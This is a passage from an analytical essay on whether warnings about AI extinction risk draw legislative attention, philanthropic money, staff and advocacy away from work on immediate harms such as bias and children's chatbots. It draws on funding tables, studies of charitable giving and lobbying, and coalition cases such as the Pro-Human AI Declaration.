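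Congress has passed one notable law on harm from AI since 2023, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which addresses an immediate harm. It requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Congress has not yet advanced its bill on extinction risk, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

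Introducing a bill takes almost none of a legislature's time, so the Act has probably taken very little time away from other AI bills. That could change in 2027 if committees hold long hearings on it. Sanders had also campaigned on jobs lost to AI, and a politician like that may be most likely to spend less time on issues outside AI.

### Decisions made during the surge

California's legislature finished on 31 August 2026 and left many AI bills for Governor Newsom to sign or veto by the end of September. The news about AI extinction risk began on 8 September, during that period, which allows a small test. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the news can sway decisions like these.

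On 10 September, while Coxon's resignation was leading the news, Newsom signed two bills on companion chatbots. One of them, SB 1119, requires operators to assess risks to child users and undergo independent child-safety audits, which no other state requires, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). On 30 September he signed a new version of the No Robo Bosses Act, having vetoed an earlier one the year before. It forbids employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on a decision by software, and requires a person to corroborate the software's output when employers rely primarily on it. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented it as one of several new worker protections.

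Unions did not get everything they demanded (CalMatters, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026). But legislation on automated firing and stricter rules for children's chatbots, two subjects on which bills had failed in 2025, became law within a month of the largest wave of news about AI extinction risk so far. If the warnings affected Newsom's choices, they did not stop him from signing these bills. The test cannot show which bills legislators will write in 2027, with the surge fresh in their minds.

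State attorneys general also took OpenAI to court. Florida sued in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped people who were considering suicide or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

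Lawsuits on this scale take months to prepare, so the states had probably begun work before September. The warnings did not lead them to drop or delay the cases. Attorneys general also have their own lawyers and can sue under existing law, so the suits needed no legislative hearing or floor vote and could have gone ahead even if a legislature had spent its whole session on superintelligence.

### Borrowed rules

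SB 1119 regulates children's chatbots with much the same tools that recent laws apply to catastrophic risk. It requires operators to assess the danger, document their assessment and let an outsider check their compliance. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would require them nationally.

Laws on extreme AI risk may have borrowed from earlier work on immediate harms, so this case does not establish that extinction warnings helped children. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination already required impact assessments, and researchers such as Buolamwini were auditing facial recognition for bias years before any state regulated frontier models. Legislators seem to be drawing on a shared set of rules, many of which came from people who worked on immediate harms.

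A committee that a legislature sets up because of one AI danger can later hear bills on others, so institutions may be easier to share across AI issues than rules are. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and others, who found that states with a committee on AI were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on it.

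## Grants, donations and staff

Joy Buolamwini's warning in October 2023 was about "valuable resources" as well as legislators' attention. Two months earlier, the Ford Foundation had awarded her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, more than the foundation's three previous grants to the group combined. Her concern, though, was about the whole field.

### Before and after the first warnings

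Besides analysing Google searches, Grunewald compiled grants that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics work, made to three organisations, including Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

| Recipient | Funder | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.57M (5 years) | $1.33M (3 years) |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | – | $0.50M (2 years) |
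| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30M | – |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20M (2 years) | $0.35M (2 years) |
| DAIR | Ford | $1.00M (3 years) | $1.10M (2 years) |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00M (2 years) | – |
| Total | | $3.07M | $3.28M |

The totals are close, but the 2023 Ford grants are worth more per year. The Algorithmic Justice League's 2023 grant comes to about $443,000 a year, compared with $114,000 for its 2021 grant. So the warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for these groups, but they could still have had a slower effect. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, and Ford may have settled the August 2023 awards before the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May.

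On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists five priorities, including democratic rights, workers and the transparency of AI models. The total may include existing funding, since the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the foundations as "already investing" that sum. The foundations gave no timeline, so there is no annual figure to compare with later ones.

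### The money in 2026

Six of those ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, joined four others in October 2025 to launch Humanity AI. They committed $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Part of the money goes through a shared fund, and the members give the rest directly. MacArthur's own first contribution was a set of grants described in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

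The shared fund announced its first grants in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for DAIR, the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several others. The total includes $10 million for an open call, which the fund launched that September for community-led projects on education, labour and culture (Humanity AI, 2026).

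Funders concerned with existential risk have far more to spend. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building (increasing the number of people and organisations in the field) in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The next table uses Coefficient Giving's own totals for the two years since. The other figures come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026.

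| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Four smaller funders | $16M | $50M |

These add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, 18 times Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, alone exceeds that average.

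The ratio is only a rough guide. Many of the digest's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Humanity AI also accounts for only part of the spending on immediate harms, since unions, civil-rights groups, universities and regulators work on them too. Much of the safety money pays for technical research, which needs expensive computing power, and some safety spending may also reduce immediate harms. The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme, for instance, covers AI's effects on young people.

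Even so, existential risk's share of philanthropic money for AI has almost certainly grown since 2024. The amount going to immediate harms seems to have grown too, if most of Humanity AI's $500 million is new money. MacArthur says it is, but a foundation can meet such a pledge partly by relabelling grants it would have made anyway.

### Whether the donors overlap

A grant for AI safety can directly displace a grant for work on bias only if the same donor might have made either. None of the foundations behind the 2023 pledge or Humanity AI appears among the safety funders in the digest. Most of the safety money comes from people who made fortunes in technology and chose this cause themselves. If they had never heard of extinction risk, they might have given to malaria prevention or kept the money rather than paid for audits of hiring software.

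Coefficient Giving funds global health as well as AI safety, so its spending can be used to check whether AI displaced other causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the funder's support for health and poverty programmes chosen by the charity evaluator GiveWell would total $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. Its spending on AI safety grew about sixfold in two years while its spending on health was also rising. Health might have received still more without the AI programme, but the funder's total budget was not fixed.

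A few funders give to both sides of the AI debate. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the budget as $10–30 million, or at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety that year. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits in October, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). But that money is for exploring how AI can help these groups, and a project such as a local arts centre trying out a chatbot is not the kind of work Buolamwini wanted funded.

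Warnings about extreme AI risk are more likely to draw money away from other AI issues among donors who have not yet picked a cause, and the number of such donors is about to grow. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A newly rich employee who has spent years hearing about extinction may never seriously consider funding a group that works on biased software. But someone who worries about AI for any reason is probably more likely than other donors to fund such a group.

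### Competition for people

Groups funded by different donors can still compete for the same staff. Coefficient Giving says that its growth is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries "to compete for top talent". A civil-liberties group that relies on grants of $500,000 would struggle to match those salaries.

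How much the two camps compete for staff depends on the job. A machine-learning researcher who joins a safety laboratory would probably otherwise have worked for an AI company or a university. The camps are more likely to compete for lawyers, lobbyists and policy analysts, and safety funders are expanding in this area. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and the digest lists further openings there. By the digest's count, 70 people work on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, whereas Humanity AI planned to start with an executive director and a small staff.

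Government has few posts for AI advisers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their money trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. If an agency has three AI advisers and all three were trained this way, it may be slower to notice a problem with benefits software, even if nobody intended that. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to record who previously employed AI policy staff, who pays them now and which issues they work on. Grant totals can't show this, because $1 million might pay for ten analysts or a few weeks of computing.

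Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. In her view, this weakens the response to AI's effects on civil rights. The White House attacked Colorado's discrimination law and New York's frontier law together, which fits her account, although the administration had its own reasons for opposing each.

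Both camps also pay for journalism. A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend $10 million on coverage of AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center to train and connect reporters who cover the subject. If the safety money creates new jobs, there will be more AI reporting overall, including some on layoffs and chatbots. If it is used to hire reporters who already covered algorithmic bias for a local paper, that paper loses its coverage unless it can afford a replacement.

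### Tornadoes and disaster appeals

Economists have studied whether a new cause takes money from older ones by looking at donations after disasters. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied giving after 327 deadly tornadoes that struck the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes suit this purpose because they are unpredictable and devastate a small area, leaving donors in the rest of the state unharmed.

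The study used tax records from about 26,940 postal districts, which covered tax-deducted donations to all registered charities. It compared giving in years with and without tornado deaths elsewhere in the state, at least 20 miles away. Each death increased donations from these districts by about $2.2 million, with a standard error of $1.1 million, so the true figure could plausibly be from almost nothing to over $4 million. The total would not have changed if people had only moved money between charities.

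Separate records showed no significant loss for charities based in the donors' districts. An earlier version of the study by Deryugina and Marx ruled out losses to these charities of more than 16 cents per extra dollar given. Neither version could test whether charities in other states lost money. The tax data also mostly describe richer households, and poorer ones may be less able to increase their giving.

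*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses daily records from 107,559 British donors with special accounts for charitable giving to track which charities gained or lost, and when. Between 2009 and 2014 these people made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities. During that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

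| Donations compared with normal | Change |
|---|---|
| Appeal charities, first 5 weeks | +381% |
| Appeal charities, all 20 weeks | +71% |
| All other charities, first 5 weeks | +10% |
| All other charities, all 20 weeks | About zero |
| Health charities, all 20 weeks | −5% |
| Total donations, all 20 weeks | Almost +7% |

Other charities received more than usual at first, then less than usual for several weeks, which cancelled out the gain. Donors had simply given earlier than they otherwise would have. If the appeals had taken all their money from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5%, and the data rule out a loss that large. The later version by Scharf and colleagues (2022) reports the same pattern.

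The loss to health charities shows that an average effect of zero can hide losses to particular causes. If warnings about extinction reduced donations to groups working on biased software by 5%, a study of all charities, or even of all AI charities, could easily miss it.

Scharf and colleagues also examined two annual British telethons, which raise money for lasting problems such as poverty and so resemble a long campaign about AI more closely than a sudden disaster does. Donations to other charities again rose in the weeks after the broadcast, but this time no dip followed. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Smith suggested that appeals remind people to give to other causes too. The 2017 paper had rejected that explanation because people who never gave to the disaster appeals did not increase their other donations.

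Political donations seem to behave differently. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. Some of those political gifts may just have been delayed, as the British data suggest, and six weeks is too short to tell. But groups that campaign for laws on AI may be more like political campaigns than food banks, so of the three studies, this one gives the least support to the view that the causes don't compete.

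### When a few funders decide

Households can give more to charity by spending less on themselves, but a foundation's programme officer usually has a set budget for the year, so an extra grant for one AI project means one fewer for another. New funding for one project is therefore more likely to displace funding for others within a foundation's AI programme than among public donors, at least until the foundation's board sets the next budget. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals even as its spending grows, because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets.

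Average donor behaviour is also a weaker guide when there are so few donors. In the British study, one person's change of mind made no difference to the result. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 money in the table above and will supply more than half in 2026. If Ford or MacArthur moved half of its AI budget to extinction risk, groups such as DAIR could lose a large part of their income within a year or two, whatever 100,000 ordinary donors did. Nothing in either foundation's announcements suggests such a change, and both have repeatedly renewed their commitment to immediate harms since the warnings began.

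The safety camp's funding is also less secure because it relies on a few wealthy donors. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that donors such as Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Such a crash would test whether the two camps compete for staff. If safety groups had been outbidding civil-rights groups for policy analysts, the civil-rights groups should find it easier to hire once safety funding ran short, unless the crash had also depleted their own funders' endowments.

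## How advocacy groups choose issues and affect one another

An advocacy group's leaders must decide which problems to spend its limited money on. Extinction warnings could influence that decision and crowd out work on immediate harms, even if no donor, voter or legislator changed their mind. For example, a digital-rights group with five lobbyists that takes up superintelligence has to move at least one of them off another issue.

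### Crowded issues and empty ones

A 1995 law requires organisations that lobby the US federal government to report which issues they work on. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) used more than 19,000 of these reports from 1996 to draw a random sample of 137 issues and count the groups active on each.

The median issue in the sample attracted 15 groups. Twenty-three issues attracted only one group each, while eight attracted more than 300 each. The most heavily lobbied 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of the lobbying, and the least lobbied half for less than 3%. Heavily lobbied issues were more likely to be sampled, so the typical issue in Washington probably drew fewer than 15 groups.

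An issue's importance only partly explains how many groups get involved. In another study that Baumgartner and Leech cite, 145 groups took part in the fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, but only 39 took part when Anthony Kennedy was nominated for the same seat. Lobbyists watch one another, joining fights that seem to be making progress and avoiding those that look hopeless, so an issue that attracts slightly more groups early on can end up attracting many more.

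When an advocacy group works on an issue that many others are already lobbying on, it has less staff time for other issues. A lobbyist for a large union told Baumgartner and Leech's team that half of his colleagues had spent more than a year on trade with China, although hundreds of other issues mattered to the union. Businesses have enough lobbyists to cover both prominent and obscure issues. On the 32 issues in the sample that involved only one or two groups, the participants included one union and one citizen group, and nearly all the others were businesses, trade associations or governments.

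Extinction warnings could plausibly do harm by drawing advocacy groups away from other issues. If civil-rights groups stopped working on a technical rule for hiring software to join a fight over superintelligence, the software's makers might be the only ones left trying to shape the rule. But any big fight could have that effect, and the one over federal preemption has probably taken more of these groups' time since 2025 than the debate over extinction has.

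The figures are 30 years old and have gaps. Organisations that spent less than $20,500 on lobbying in six months did not have to register, and nobody had to report protests, lawsuits or media campaigns, which small groups often rely on.

Leech and colleagues (2005) argued in *Drawing Lobbyists* that lobbyists gather on issues where officials are already active. If so, long hearings on superintelligence would change what advocacy groups work on as well as what the committee does.

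### Gatekeepers

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why international campaigners take up some causes and not others, using surveys, focus groups and an analysis of their websites. She concluded that a few well-connected organisations strongly influence which issues the rest consider important. Staff at these influential organisations judge a proposed issue partly on its merits and partly on who is bringing it and how it fits with their existing work.

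Her case studies, which she listed on the blog Duck of Minerva, were campaigns to make amends to civilians harmed in lawful military operations, to ban infant male circumcision, and to ban autonomous weapons. The last is an early example of advocacy about AI. For years a few campaigners tried without success to interest the big humanitarian organisations in weapons that choose their own targets. Then Human Rights Watch took the lead, and organisations that had avoided the subject quickly joined.

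Carpenter found the choice of target puzzling too. She wrote in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that the campaigners set out to ban weapons that did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of. They could have chosen depleted uranium munitions, which reportedly harm thousands of people in war zones, or armed drones, which already worried the public.

Campaigners picked a future danger over two present ones, which looks very much like what critics of extinction warnings fear. But public alarm can't have been the reason if the public had barely heard of the weapons. The decision by Human Rights Watch, a central organisation, to get involved mattered more. It is also unclear whether campaigners would have taken up either of the other causes if Human Rights Watch had stayed out.

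Large funders in AI are well placed to act as gatekeepers. A few decisions at Coefficient Giving, Ford and MacArthur may influence what their grantees work on more than the number of warnings the public hears does.

### Rivals and recruits

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald compared social movements to industries in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). Organisations with similar goals compete for the same supporters' time and money, much as firms compete for customers. Many of these supporters are "conscience constituents", people who back a cause without expecting to benefit from it. McCarthy and Zald predicted that more money would bring more organisations into a movement, and that newcomers to a crowded field would choose narrower goals.

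On this view, groups that warn about extinction compete most closely with each other. A new organisation might do better to specialise in a subject with fewer competitors, such as how chatbots affect children. Growth in one camp could therefore push some of its newcomers towards the other camp's subjects.

David Meyer and Nancy Whittier described a more cooperative process in *Social Movement Spillover* (1994). They studied how the American peace movement of the 1980s adopted some of the women's movement's ideas, tactics, leaders and ways of organising. They identified four routes for this influence: formal coalitions, overlapping social circles, people who belong to both movements, and changes one movement makes to the political conditions the other works in.

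People are now moving into AI campaigning in this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer visited an eight-week fellowship for online video makers in Berkeley, held among people who worry about extinction. The fellows included former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, and videos about either job losses or catastrophe counted. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work.

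A programme with roots in the safety movement supported videos about an immediate harm. But a climate activist who spends eight weeks making videos about AI has less time for climate work. As in Zhu's model of public attention, some of the loss is to causes outside AI.

### What a radical group does to its neighbours

A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme aims or tactics than the rest. It might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

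Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The first group's aims and tactics varied between participants. In the animal rights experiment, its activists either held peaceful marches or did things like dousing meat trucks with blood. In the climate change experiment, they either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

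| Opinion of the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but each of these gains was only about 0.13 or 0.14 standard deviations. The radical groups lost support, and people's views on the wider cause, such as climate policy, did not change.

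In the climate experiment, giving the first group more radical aims had no significant effect on what people thought of the moderate group. Some people read that the first group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others read that it wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the two groups one after the other encourages people to contrast them. With more time in between, a bad impression of the first group might spread to the second. Some evidence against that comes from London, where Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protests, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, within about two weeks.

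Other results are less encouraging for moderates. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical flank increased support for moderates in an experiment about university catering, but in one about fracking it only reduced support for the radicals. In six experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' cause. But Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports mostly positive preliminary results from British tests of people's reactions to real news articles.

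Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI groups. If the climate result carries over, most extinction warnings would do little for moderate AI groups, because the people who issue them combine radical aims with ordinary tactics. Those who demand a ban on superintelligence, for example, mostly write letters, publish books and hold marches. Stop AI comes closest to being a radical flank, and UnHerd likens its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

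Opponents can also try to use radical acts to discredit moderates. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among the industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", the Inquirer reports. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents convince the public that the two factions are the same. That may be easier with AI, since participants in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment tended to treat very different systems as a single thing. A group that audits hiring software could then lose support over an attack it had no part in.

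### How far apart ethics and safety are

The split between AI ethics and AI safety shows up in who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on ethics or safety. They then sorted papers and authors by which field's keywords appeared.

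| | Safety only | Ethics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. If the specialists had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%. This is strong evidence of a divide, but it seems to cover only part of the field. They also report that safety authors stayed within their camp 73.5% of the time and ethics authors 68.2%. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the 83.1% figure excludes everyone who published on both subjects, who by their own count are half of the regular authors.

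The size of this middle group is uncertain because a single keyword is enough to put a paper on one side or the other. Someone with nine papers on safety and one that mentions fairness counts as working on both. Still, the finding that "over four out of every five collaborations" are between specialists in the same camp overstates how separate the camps are.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, but it does so only slightly more than in a network with randomly assigned labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, compared with 52.9% when they shuffled the labels. Most research networks have a few such hubs. Better evidence of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

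Because the study pools six years of data, it can't show whether the 2023 warnings widened the gap. It also measures who works together, which reveals little about hostility between the two sides. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes that hostility in detail. People on the ethics side complain that safety researchers come from a narrow, privileged background, ignore expertise on present harms, and have been better at placing allies in government. Safety researchers complain that their critics answer them with insults and accusations of eugenics, and argue that working only on bias may be like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

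Bristow and colleagues trace much of this to one factual disagreement over whether uncontrollable AI is at all likely. They also point out that many people fit neither stereotype, and that both camps distrust the companies and support many of the same policies.

### The New Orleans declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers. The guest list was so secret that nobody knew who else was coming, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report from The Verge that the Institute for Family Studies reposted. A declaration followed on 4 March.

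This was unusual. The 2026 essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complained that almost no major AI safety organisation had tried to build coalitions.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings. Only seven come under the heading about keeping humans in charge. One of those would ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The rest cover topics such as monopolies, children, privacy, addiction and legal liability. One of these would require companies to test chatbots for their effects on suicidal thoughts before release.

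The partners had different goals. The ban was a natural priority for the Future of Life Institute, which had been warning about extreme risks long before ChatGPT. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human"* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, wanted AI to serve families and American workers, and accused Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project". Other conservatives had religious objections. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes Christians who see AI as a "false god". It also describes a letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked that powerful models be tested and approved before release.

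On the left, Ekō's campaign page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers surveillance, disinformation, addicted children, rising energy and health-care bills, and billionaires. The unions that signed the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The principle closest to their usual concerns is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support.

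Meredith Whittaker also signed, less than three years after calling warnings like Hinton's a distraction. She may not have changed her mind, because signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The Inquirer notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its worst fears.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is the best example so far of a group concerned with extinction using its money and contacts to promote action on immediate harms. But none of its 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, and neither the Algorithmic Justice League nor Timnit Gebru's DAIR is among the 42 organisations whose logos appear at the top of its website.

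The most likely reason is that discrimination divides the partners. Conservatives and progressives can both support protecting children from chatbots, but the Trump administration had attacked Colorado's discrimination law as "woke", and some of the signatories are the president's allies. State legislatures showed a similar pattern in 2026, passing laws on chatbots while broad bills on discrimination failed. Broad coalitions tend to drop issues their members disagree about, so a coalition on AI and children would probably have dropped discrimination even if it had never mentioned extinction.

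### Hickok's objection

Merve Hickok complains that rival funding has polarised the field at the expense of civil rights. Her complaint is partly about issues that get left out in this way. According to the Inquirer, the best-funded opponents are the safety movement and the super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. Civil-rights groups are on neither side. If officials sort every proposal into "for AI safety" or "against", a bill on biased benefits software may attract opposition for reasons unrelated to its content.

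She is probably right about the White House, which attacked frontier and discrimination laws together, but California's governor has treated the two kinds of bill differently. In 2024 he vetoed a frontier bill but signed several on immediate harms, and in 2025 he signed a frontier law but vetoed the first version of the No Robo Bosses Act, on automated firing. Money can't be the only cause of tension between the camps because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, the tension goes back years before 2023, to a time when both had much less to spend.

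A researcher could test the charge by checking whether legislators' votes on frontier AI bills now predict their votes on discrimination bills better than they used to. Ordinary party loyalty could produce the same result, so the researcher would also need to show that the link grew faster where the two camps spent more.

Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the declaration alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, two of the groups that campaign hardest against superintelligence, so she evidently doesn't see working with them as part of the problem.

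### Climate change and older environmental causes

Environmental groups faced a similar situation when climate change became a global cause alongside older ones such as wildlife and clean air. Some conservationists feared that it would displace the older causes.

*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux et al., 2018) compared newspaper coverage of climate change and biodiversity in the United States, Canada and Britain from 1991 to 2016. Climate change got up to eight times as much coverage, and differences in the amount of research could not explain the gap. Because the paper compares shares of coverage, it doesn't show that biodiversity would have had more if nobody had worried about the climate. Conservation also kept its own charities and its own treaty, under which governments agreed in 2022 to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030.

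The effect of climate campaigns on local harms depended a lot on the remedy they sought. A coal plant emits both carbon dioxide and soot, so closing it helps both the climate and the people who live nearby. The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign made both arguments against individual plants. By 2020 the owners of more than half of America's coal plants had closed them or agreed to, although cheap natural gas was a major cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also counts linking immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term risk as one of the climate movement's successes.

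Carbon trading divided the same movement. Under California's scheme, a refinery can buy permits and keep polluting its neighbourhood while emissions fall somewhere else. Environmental justice groups sued the state over its plans in 2009. *Carbon Trading, Co-Pollutants, and Environmental Equity* (Cushing et al., 2018) found that 52% of regulated facilities had higher average in-state greenhouse gas emissions after trading began, which seemed to support the groups' fears. But the study compared emissions before and after trading began, while the economy was recovering from a recession. *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2023) estimated what would have happened without the scheme and concluded that it had narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged communities and others.

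Efforts to cut emissions sometimes harmed wildlife directly. The Ivanpah solar plant in the Mojave Desert reduced emissions but was built on the habitat of a threatened tortoise. Solar power and tortoise conservation required the same land there, whereas the campaigners against coal and the coal plant's neighbours wanted the same thing.

### When groups combine

AI policy includes remedies of both kinds. One of the declaration's principles would stop companies from using AI to avoid legal responsibility. That would help the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot, and it would give developers more reason to avoid a catastrophe. A rule that covers only the few most expensive models would do much less for someone rejected for a job by a cheap screening program. Advocates for the two causes are more likely to cooperate on legal responsibility than on a rule for the most expensive models, whatever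 they think about extinction.

A shared opponent can unite groups that have little else in common. Baumgartner and Leech report that in 1999 environmental groups and carmakers lobbied together for stricter limits on sulphur in petrol, because the carmakers wanted oil companies to bear more of the cost of cleaner air. Federal preemption has similarly united camps in the AI debate, because it threatens laws that each of them values. Such alliances can end once the dispute is over. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with more than 50 member organisations, is an attempt at a more lasting alliance. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and it plans to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy.

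Cooperation is safer when groups have separate funders, because neither group loses income when the other grows. This could change if AI safety donors began to pay for joint campaigns. A small civil-rights group that came to depend on those donors might drift towards the donors' main interests, and its leaders might not notice until the group had stopped working on bias.

Trust between the two sides is harder to build, because many on the ethics side remember colleagues who lost jobs or were ignored for raising problems that companies now claim to care about, and many on the safety side are tired of being called frauds. Bristow and colleagues put some hope in "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea is persuasive because nobody expected it. Whittaker's signature on a text against superintelligence is one example. A prominent safety group that had its own lobbyists work on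 a discrimination bill would be another, and this would take more effort than signing a text.

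## Broad awareness work or targeted policy work

An AI safety group that wants a law can do awareness work or targeted policy work. Awareness work aims to inform or alarm the general public, for example through books, videos, open letters and protests. Targeted policy work focuses on particular officials and decisions, for example by drafting a bill or briefing legislators. Critics of extinction warnings mostly object to awareness work. A private meeting about superintelligence takes half an hour of a legislator's time, but it doesn't take up newspaper space or change what voters worry about.

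### From elite institutions to YouTube

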